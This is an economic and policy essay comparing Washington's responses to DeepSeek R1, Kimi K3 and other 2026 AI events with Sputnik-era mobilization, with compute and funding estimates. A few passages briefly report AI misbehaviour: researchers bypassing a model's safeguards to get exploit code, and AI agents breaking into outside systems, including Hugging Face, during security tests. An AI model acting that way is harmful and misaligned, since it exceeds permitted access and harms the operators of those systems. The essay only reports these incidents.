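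### Tabarrok's contrast with 1957

In *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok compared the American responses to the two events. After Sputnik, he wrote, the United States invested heavily in science and education and attracted talent from abroad. After DeepSeek, Trump proposed to cut the NSF by 56 percent, attacked universities and raised tariffs, while foreign scientists left or stayed away. Tabarrok saw "resolve and competition" in the first response and "anxiety and retreat" in the second, and asked his readers why they were so different.

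Haley Stevens (2025), the senior Democrat at the April hearing, made a similar complaint. She called R1 a wake-up call and took a rumored two-thirds cut to the NSF as a sign that the country was "packing it up and going home".

But Tabarrok was writing about cuts the president had requested, and Congress rejected nearly all of them. He concedes that private research may make up for some cuts to public research, since the big technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the federal government does. In 1957 there was no large private space industry to take over the work.

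But companies have little reason to pay for research that won't earn them money. Fist told the House subcommittee that companies were more interested in finding commercial uses for models than in making the models secure and reliable or understanding how they work inside. Companies also don't replace the NSF's grants to astronomers and biologists.

The cuts were also probably not a response to DeepSeek. Trump wanted a smaller civilian government and was in conflict with universities for other reasons, and he would probably have proposed similar cuts if R1 had never appeared. If so, DeepSeek was too weak a shock to prevent cuts that were already coming.

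Tabarrok's account of the response to Sputnik also covers more than a decade, including NASA's budget at the height of the Moon program. He doubts that easier immigration was a direct result of Sputnik. A fairer comparison would cover only the first two years after each shock, but the difference would still be large. NASA, the education act and a tripled NSF budget all came within about a year of Sputnik, while Congress held the NSF's budget almost level after DeepSeek. The CHIPS Act of 2022 had set a target of $18.9 billion for the NSF by 2027, more than twice what it received in 2026.

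### A threat with no obvious remedy

After Sputnik, Congress could see what to fund, such as rockets, satellites and science teachers. It was much less clear what to fund in response to a Chinese company training a good model cheaply.

One proposal, from Atalan, was for the government to "double down" on AI infrastructure, even though he thought the main news was that DeepSeek needed less of it. His two views are consistent if a company with DeepSeek's methods and ten times as many chips would build a still better model. But in that case American companies already had good reason to buy the chips, and were doing so with their own money.

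American developers could copy DeepSeek's methods for free, because the company had published them. In 1957 the Soviets kept their rocket designs secret, so the United States had to develop its own, but in 2025 an American engineer could download R1 and read how DeepSeek had trained it. A government program to match R1's efficiency would have paid for methods that were already available.

Chip controls were even harder to agree on. ChinaFile reports that DeepSeek's success convinced some people that the controls were futile or even counterproductive. Fist disagreed, calling them the main, and perhaps only, obstacle to Chinese parity. He pointed out that DeepSeek's founder had complained about the shortage of advanced chips and had said that money was never the problem. Gregory Allen, in *DeepSeek*, his testimony at the April hearing, was also worried about progress at Huawei, the Chinese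 company trying to replace Nvidia's chips with its own. Both views of the controls fit the evidence, because nobody knows how good R1 would have been if DeepSeek could have bought any chips it wanted.

Fist's proposals show that a sensible response could be modest. He thought Washington's real failure was being surprised by public research done with chips it knew about. He recommended that the government form a team of people who had worked on advanced models to evaluate foreign ones before they made headlines. He also wanted prizes for open-weight American models, a large research effort on how models work inside, secure data centers and faster permits for power plants. Some of this would be expensive, but most of it needed skilled people and rule changes more than a large appropriation.

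R1 helps test whether mobilization requires a remedy that money can buy, because nearly all the shocks of 1940 to 1961 had one. R1 had no clear remedy, and the weak federal response is consistent with that requirement. But R1 also involved no attack and came under a president who wanted to cut science spending, so this case can't show which of the three factors mattered most.

### How officials and the public described it

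People disagreed about what kind of event R1's release was. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder compare four sets of texts from the months after the release: official American documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They summarize the results under the themes of sovereignty, scale and openness. Each theme links something physical, such as a chip, a data center or a file of model weights, to a political story.

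The Nvidia chips behind R1 had a different meaning in each set:

| Texts | Main way of describing the chip |
| --- | --- |
| U.S. government | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Reddit | Nvidia's share price |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed |
| Zhihu | A sign that China still depends on Nvidia's software |

American officials treated DeepSeek's success as a reason for tighter export controls. Xinhuanet cited the chips DeepSeek used as evidence that controls only push Chinese companies to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu were proud of DeepSeek but noted that it still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Although R1 was more efficient, neither government concluded that it needed fewer data centers. American officials called for more energy and faster construction.

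Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps bring one about. Officials cite the race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then point to the results as proof that the race is real. Their best example is export controls, which led Nvidia to make the H800. A Chinese company did well with that chip, and American officials took its success as a reason for more controls.

The study compares language, so it can't show that the talk caused any particular policy. Reddit and Zhihu users who discuss AI models also know and care more about the subject than most Americans or Chinese do. The argument fits restrictions and private building better than the federal budget. American officials talked about a race with China throughout 2025 and 2026, but the science agencies' budgets stayed about level. DeepSeek did not keep up the pressure. Its next major model, V4, trailed its American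 competitors on standard tests when it was released in April 2026, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

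## How did Washington respond to the AI shocks of 2026?

In June 2026 the U.S. government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest AI models because officials feared hackers could misuse them. On July 16, two weeks after the models came back, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored almost as well as those models on general tests. More alarms about American AI companies followed in September and December.

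Only Kimi K3 was a threat shock, because it changed what Americans believed about a rival. The other alarms concerned American companies, although officials worried that hostile foreigners might use those companies' models. Fear of misuse was a reason to hold American models back, but fear of China was a reason to release them sooner.

### The June order

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces Trump's June 2 executive order to that announcement in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners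 get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability.

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It provides no new money but directs the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programs have funds available for AI tools that detect software flaws.

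On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department put both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

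Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what had alarmed officials. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested whether a set of older and weaker models could write the same code, and all of them could, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order removed an American model for something a Chinese model could also do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, though it reports that government testers agreed its safeguards were very strong.

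*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised officials early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for government tests.

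The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called this use of export law novel. If the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The legal basis for a general permit system is also weak. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory one unless a law supported it.

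OpenAI also came under pressure, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider launch on about July 8. In his Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner concluded that the government now had a licensing system in all but name. The administration still had not published its voluntary framework in October, when he returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) for the legal site Lawfare. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

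The delays were short, nineteen days for Fable 5 and about twelve for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's agreement to wait, two weeks after it saw what had happened to Anthropic, is better evidence for Conner's argument. Companies may now seek permission even though no law requires it.

### How close Kimi K3 came

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its general index, behind Fable 5 and the strongest version of GPT-5.6. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

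| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | about 60 |
| Average cost of a task on the index | $0.94 | $1.04 (GPT-5.6) and $2.75 (Fable 5) |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws used to run any code the attacker wants, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 was therefore close behind in general ability but well behind in hacking. The hacking scores may still make it look safer than it was, because the testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten tries.

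In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the American lead had shrunk from six to eight months to "a matter of weeks". Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 but still trailed it. Anthropic had also announced Mythos three months before Kimi K3, so release dates understate how early American companies had such abilities. The estimate of "weeks" is fair only for the general-purpose models that the public could use.

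Kimi K3's price was less surprising than R1's had been in January 2025. It cost $15 per million output tokens, about seven times as much as R1, and Artificial Analysis found that it cost only slightly less per task than GPT-5.6. Officials worried more about Kimi K3's open weights. Once people had downloaded the model, neither Moonshot nor any government could withdraw it as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5.

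### What chip stocks did

On the morning of July 17, the main index of American chip stocks fell 3.9 percent. Leon and Stamm report in *US stocks plunge as concerns of ‘DeepSeek 2.0’ hit chipmakers* that investors talked of a "DeepSeek 2.0". The drop put the index in a bear market, which usually means a fall of at least 20 percent from the last peak, so the index must already have been about 17 percent below its June peak before most investors had heard of Kimi K3.

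The index lost 21 percent over July, its worst month since October 2008. *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026) attributes much of the turmoil to doubts about how long technology companies could keep spending so much on AI. Growing competition and cheaper open models added to those doubts. Nvidia's shares rose over the month, whereas they had fallen 17 percent in a single day after R1.

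Chinese shares also fell on July 17, with the Shanghai market dropping 3 percent, led by chipmakers, according to Asia Times. The drop is better explained by a fear that both countries were buying too many chips than by a belief that China was simply overtaking the United States, which should have lifted Chinese chipmakers. Amazon and Microsoft still reaffirmed plans in late July to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI over the following year.

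### Four explanations and no request for money

David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief AI adviser and still led an advisory council on science and technology, blamed American rules. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he complained about bans on new data centers and the push for agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Fortune (2026) reported that he also attacked the companies' own safeguards, singling out Anthropic. Two weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, the analysis firm Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) had already warned that the limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could slow American companies and help Chinese ones.

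Others drew different lessons. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* (Constantin, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, compared about $1 trillion of American investment with China's spending and wanted Congress to investigate.

On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had gained access in Thailand to advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bars Chinese firms from buying, and had probably trained models on them (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled American models, meaning that it had trained its own model on their answers. He named Fable 5 as a main target (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing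 from Anthropic*).

Fable 5 was available to the public for only three days in June and fifteen in July before Kimi K3 came out, which limits how much it could have contributed. Moonshot might have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, or relied more on older American models. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that companies in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

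None of these explanations leads naturally to a larger federal budget. Sacks wanted fewer rules, Khosla's complaint points to easier immigration, and Kratsios's points to stricter enforcement. Marcus doubted whether the existing investment was worthwhile.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

By July 20 officials were reviving an effort to ban leading Chinese models on cybersecurity grounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to look into distillation. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* predicted that the administration would put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply. The article also reported that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open-weight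 models.

Using the list would have been a change of course, because before Kimi K3 the government had added nobody to it since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. In a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, a former Commerce Department official took the gap as a sign that trade policy was overriding security. The department did impose a restriction, in guidance meant to stop American chips from reaching Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it issued that guidance before Kimi K3 appeared. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* suggests that such chips may have been getting through for almost a year.

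A ban on the models themselves would be hard to enforce because anyone can copy a downloaded model. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) adds that developers elsewhere would keep using Chinese models, leaving American researchers at a disadvantage. Its best example is from that same month, when an OpenAI agent in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model as part of its defense. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also dismissed concerns about Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

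Four months later, some restrictions were still only proposals. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs also wanted the United States to build up its own open models.

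### September: alarm in Washington, talks with Xi

Anthropic disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which models had broken into outside systems during security tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to the danger surged after his warning.

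The alarm crossed party lines, with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders jointly urging the government to slow the AI arms race. Trump responded by going "full speed ahead" (Oliphant, 2026, *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*).

Trump's position was less consistent than that phrase suggests, because his administration had held back two companies' models in June. But it did so after warnings about hacking and for only a few weeks, whereas Bannon and Sanders wanted a general slowdown, which would have conflicted with Trump's aim of beating China.

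Trump also held talks on AI with China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September and November. The two governments had begun discussing AI safety earlier, and opponents of a ban on Chinese models had warned in July that a ban might undo the progress of those discussions. The administration still described AI as a race. Rivals can discuss shared dangers while competing, but a president negotiating with Xi has a reason to avoid calling China an urgent threat. That makes a large request to Congress somewhat less likely.

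### December: codes and bills

In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the codes that protect bank payments and private messages. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the NSA wanted only a small team to continue the work and to coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

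In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated December 5, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody could assume the discoveries would stay within a few companies or one country.

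Congress was considering broader rules. In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a House bill that would require independent audits and public reports from the largest AI developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. After the attack on Hugging Face, other members proposed a "kill switch" for AI, as Platformer reported in *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*.

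By December 4 there were three main proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

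All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Schiff's bill would explicitly give the government a power that Conner thinks it already exercises without a law.

### Control instead of money

Washington's responses fall into four kinds: access controls, which limit who can use a particular model, chip or research finding; regulation, which sets general rules for every company; new funding; and diplomacy.

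| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Result by early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2 | Executive order on early government access to models | control of access | framework finished but unpublished |
| June 12 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | control of access | lifted June 30 |
| June 26 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | control of access | wider launch cleared in July |
| From July | Proposed limits on Chinese models | control of access | House chairs still recommending limits in November |
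| July 22 | More than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission | money | drawn from existing agencies |
| July to December | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | regulation | none is law |
| September and November | Talks between Trump and Xi | diplomacy | two rounds held |
| December | NSA's request to pause cryptography research | control of access | no pause announced |

Five of the eight items are attempts to control access, and the only one involving much money used existing funds. Kratsios announced that money on the same day he accused Moonshot, but the two events were probably unrelated, because agencies can't have chosen 278 research projects in the six days since Kimi K3's release.

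Control is attractive partly because it is quick. The June 12 order took effect immediately, while new money or general rules would need approval from Congress. Control is also better suited to the danger that worried officials most, since a bigger budget does not stop a hacker from misusing a model that is already available.

Congress may still approve new money in response to Kimi K3. It created NASA about nine months after Sputnik and passed the National Defense Education Act about five weeks after that. On that schedule, a comparable response might not come until the spring or summer of 2027.

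### Is control an early stage of mobilization?

An opposing reading is that these controls are the start of a mobilization. A government can't direct an industry it doesn't understand, and in 2026 officials gained early access to models, classified tests to rank them, and company staff to work with. The NSA's request to pause cryptography research looks similar to American physicists' agreement in 1940 to hold back papers on uranium fission. Two years after that agreement, the Army took over the effort to build an atomic bomb.

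The broader history gives this reading less support. Roosevelt asked Congress for billions of dollars in 1940, more than a year before officials limited car production. Truman was already expanding the armed forces when he asked for economic controls in July 1950. In both cases the government restricted civilian production to free materials for weapons. In 2026 it mostly restricted the use of finished products, which frees no resources for anything else.

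Controls can also last for years without leading to mobilization. In 1981 a group of academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, and no national program followed. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and federal AI spending has remained small. The physicists' secrecy did come before the Manhattan Project, but the country was already at war when the Army took over.

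The opposing reading would become stronger if the government began to direct resources as well as restrict access, for example by reserving chips or data centers for its own use, or by seeking a large funding increase in its budget request for fiscal year 2028, due in early 2027. The closest step so far is Anthropic's promise of computing power for government tests, made when the company got its models back.

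## How much could a mobilization add to what firms already spend on AI?

American firms now invest a larger share of GDP in AI than the government spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program in their peak years. A new federal program the size of Apollo would add a little under a third to that investment. Much of the money would push up prices, because makers of advanced chips and memory already have more orders than they can fill. The government could probably speed up the largest training runs more by concentrating the chips that companies already own than by paying for new ones.

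### What firms spend in 2026

*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), puts American investment in data centers, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Part of that is probably office equipment that firms would have bought without AI, so spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend is a better measure of the AI boom. That spending reached 1.3 percent of GDP, or about $430 billion a year, in the third quarter of 2026.

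*AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, gives a similar figure of 1.4 percent for the first quarter. Epoch AI also counts only above-trend spending on computers, but includes all data center construction and makes its own estimate for networking equipment.

Company accounts show larger totals. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 and more in 2027. Adding Oracle brings the 2026 total above $800 billion, about twice the 2025 figure, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). But these totals include spending abroad and on things other than AI. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to parts of the company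 outside its cloud business.

The newsletter Apricitas Economics uses a broader measure that also includes software investment and totals more than $1 trillion a year, or 3.5 percent of GDP.

### Past programs at today's GDP

The usual yardsticks are the peak years of the Manhattan Project, at about 0.4 percent of GDP, and Apollo, at about 0.8 percent. Epoch AI (2025) gave both figures in a November 2025 newsletter and expected investment in AI data centers to reach about 1 percent of GDP by the end of that year. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written by Epoch AI researchers in July, uses the same shares and explains that the 0.8 percent is for all of NASA, so it overstates the cost of Apollo alone. NASA's 1966 spending works out to slightly less, at 0.7 percent of GDP.

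Private firms' spending passed the Apollo program's, as a share of GDP, some time ago. Five large technology companies spent 0.82 percent of GDP on capital projects in 2024, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The two are comparable only in size, since the companies, unlike Apollo, hope to earn their money back from customers.

The St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* put GDP at an annual rate of $32.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent before adjustment for inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That brings GDP to about $33 trillion a year, so 1 percent of GDP is about $330 billion.

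| Precedent | Share of GDP | Equivalent today, per year | Compared with private investment of $840 billion | Data centers it could buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $130 billion | about a sixth | 3 gigawatts |
| NASA during Apollo, peak year | 0.8% | $260 billion | just under a third | 6 gigawatts |
| Korean War, increase over three years | 9% | $3 trillion | three and a half times | 72 gigawatts |
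| Second World War, increase in 1942 alone | 20% | $6.6 trillion | nearly eight times | 160 gigawatts |

The last column uses Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a large AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt of power it can draw. About two-thirds of that pays for computing equipment. Epoch AI's estimate in November 2025 was $29 billion, but the two figures may not cover the same things, so the difference doesn't show how much prices have risen.

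The bottom two rows are far beyond what anyone could spend on data centers in a year. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports a forecast that peak electricity demand will grow by 224 gigawatts, or 24 percent, over ten years. That implies a 2025 peak of about 930 gigawatts, and data centers drawing 160 gigawatts would use about a sixth of it. Spending on Korea and the Second World War also included soldiers, ships and food. In a mobilization of that size today, AI would probably be one program among many.

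An Apollo-sized program is more realistic, but it would be smaller than the latest annual increase in private spending. The five companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's total are spending about $400 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. He projects that American AI investment will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. If he is right, a program that began in 2028 would add even less relative to private spending.

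The addition can also be expressed as time saved. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the government spent $260 billion a year on top of what firms were spending, and prices did not rise, the country would have about 31 percent more compute, equal to a little over three months of growth at that rate. An increase the size of the Korean War's, if it all went to AI, would be worth about a year and a half of growth.

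### Epoch AI's two-year estimate

Berg and Ho found a much larger gain for an Apollo-sized budget, about two years, because they considered a project in which the government takes control of private companies' AI chips and uses them together. They also assumed the project would have enough political support and looked mainly at the physical limits.

Their first calculation started with $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of 2025 GDP that NASA received at its peak. They subtracted a fifth for costs other than hardware. Nvidia's H100, then a standard AI chip, could do about 22 billion operations a second for each dollar it cost, and they expected this to improve by 30 percent a year. They assumed a training run of 100 days, with the chips working at 40 percent of their top speed. They then doubled the result because the chips can run about twice as fast when they use less precise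 numbers.

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29

The answer is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, usually written as FLOP.

Their second calculation adds up the chips that Americans were likely to own anyway. The country had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware and would add another $230 billion a year if Nvidia's sales trend continued. Together that would equal about 27 million H100s, and Berg and Ho estimate that a run on them would reach 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That looks too high. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so under the first calculation's assumptions, 27 million of them would do about 1.9 × 10^29, very close to their headline figure of 2 × 10^29.

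A training run of that size would be about 500 times as large as the biggest one then known, for xAI's Grok 3, and about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Epoch AI had been projecting that the compute used for the largest runs would grow fourfold each year. At that rate, 500-fold growth takes about four and a half years, so the industry would reach that size in the second half of 2029. Berg and Ho thought a national project could reach it by the end of 2027.

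#### Enough power?

They examined power more closely than any other limit. They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. A power plant of more than 3 gigawatts normally takes about five years to build. But developers had recently planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants for 2027, and the government could direct that power to the project. It could also enlarge the sites already under construction at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania and take electricity from nearby plants.

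The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. By Berg and Ho's figures, an H100 in a server needs about 1,275 watts, so 27 million of them would need 38 gigawatts with cooling. Newer chips are more efficient, but if they averaged twice the efficiency, the total would still be 19 gigawatts. The 7.4-gigawatt estimate seems to be based on the assumption that chips working at 40 percent of their top speed need only 40 percent of their full power. Van Nieuwerburgh's newer cost estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt also implies a higher number, because $244 billion a year for three years would pay for about 18 gigawatts.

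That is more than twice the new gas capacity Berg and Ho were counting on, and about four times the 4.5 gigawatts planned for Homer City. A project could spread the chips over several sites, but then it would have to run one training job across long distances.

#### Whose chips?

Berg and Ho point out that their $244 billion a year is about what Nvidia's sales trend already implied, so their project buys few chips that companies would not have bought. It gains time by putting all the chips under one organization and using them for a single run. They estimate that pooling alone, with no increase in the share of chips used for the largest run, would multiply the leading project's compute by four or five. At fourfold growth a year, pooling accounts for about one of the two years gained.

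The industry has since grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI estimated that customers worldwide had received the equivalent of about 15 million H100s by late 2025. If that total also grew 2.6-fold over the next year, it reached about 39 million by late 2026. Berg and Ho expected Americans to own 27 million at the end of 2027, which would be about 70 percent of that total. The United States may therefore already have enough chips for their project, or nearly enough, without any federal program.

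Pooling compute could still make a large difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that the Abilene site could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, a fiftieth of the compute in Berg and Ho's run. But Epoch AI expects the top companies may use a much larger share of all compute within a few years, in which case the government would gain less by pooling it.

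Pooling also takes chips away from people who are using them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for the text AI models produce was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Devoting most of the country's chips to one training run for 100 days would cut off many paying customers.

Berg and Ho acknowledge other problems. Developers usually need smaller experiments before a very large run, and more chips can't shorten that stage much. A government might take such a drastic step only during a crisis over Taiwan, when Nvidia would struggle to get chips made. A project starting in early 2027 would have only a few months to prepare if it were to finish by the end of that year, so the two-year estimate is now more useful for the size of the gain than for the date.

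### Few idle workers or factories

In 1940 the government could order weapons from plants that the Depression had left half empty. In November 2026, Furman described an economy at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above its target. The closest thing to idle capacity is in construction. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent, and spending on factories fell 22 percent. Some of the builders who did that work are presumably available for data centers, although crews that put up warehouses may not be able to wire a data center.

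Construction labor is also a fairly small part of the problem. A site like Abilene takes a few thousand workers around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The chips cost more than the buildings, and most are imported. Furman assumes that imports account for 75 percent of the extra investment overall and about 90 percent of computer spending. The war economy of the 1940s, by contrast, depended mostly on American steel mills and car plants, which the government could direct.

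TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more (Scientific American, *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*). Memory chips are also scarce. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices of memory chips and some other data center goods had surged enough to raise overall inflation. They expected prices might rise further as demand outgrew production capacity.

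Even the richest buyers have to wait for capacity. In October Microsoft cut its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Google had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, mostly for computing capacity, equipment and energy. A federal program would compete with orders like these, much as the Army competed for machine tools in 1940.

#### When money raises prices

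Extra money raises output if suppliers have spare plants or can build new ones quickly. Otherwise, buyers bid against one another for the same goods. Suppose the government wants to buy AI equipment equal to 30 percent of current production, and a 10 percent rise in price leads suppliers to make 2 percent more and private firms to buy 5 percent less. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has good estimates for such a large and sudden order.

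Equipment prices would have to rise by about 43 percent. Suppliers would then produce about 9 percent more, and private firms would buy about 21 percent less. The government would get all the equipment it wanted, but companies would otherwise have bought more than two-thirds of it. The country's compute would be about one month ahead of where it would have been, compared with three months if prices had stayed the same.

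Over several years, suppliers could expand production much more. High prices and long contracts give TSMC and memory makers a reason to build factories, and the government could promise to buy their output. Epoch AI thinks speeding up chip production would still require "dramatic economic changes", because AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Federal money would add much more if private investment collapsed. The five largest spenders are on course to spend more on capital projects in 2026 than their businesses bring in, so they increasingly rely on loans, leases and outside investors. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. But if investors lost confidence, some chip factories and construction crews would fall idle. The government could then put them back to work by buying compute that nobody else was going to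 build.

### What the government could add besides money

Berg and Ho suggest using priority orders under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to get generating equipment for an AI project quickly. They note that officials invoked the act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Manhattan Project had a similar privilege, an AAA priority rating.

Priority orders help one buyer at the expense of others, and they bind only suppliers subject to American law. They could make an Ohio factory deliver a transformer to a federal data center before a local utility, but they could not make TSMC produce more chips in Taiwan. Berg and Ho also expect the act to let the government requisition power supplies, but Congress let the act's general requisition authority lapse in 1953.

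President Trump has used the act's provisions on expanding production instead. On April 20, 2026, he signed five determinations covering the power grid, large energy projects, petroleum, coal and natural gas, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The grid determination (Federal Register, 2026) declares that transformers, transmission lines, circuit breakers and the special steel used in transformers are essential to national defense. The Energy Department can now offer grants or loans to expand production of these goods, or promise to buy them.

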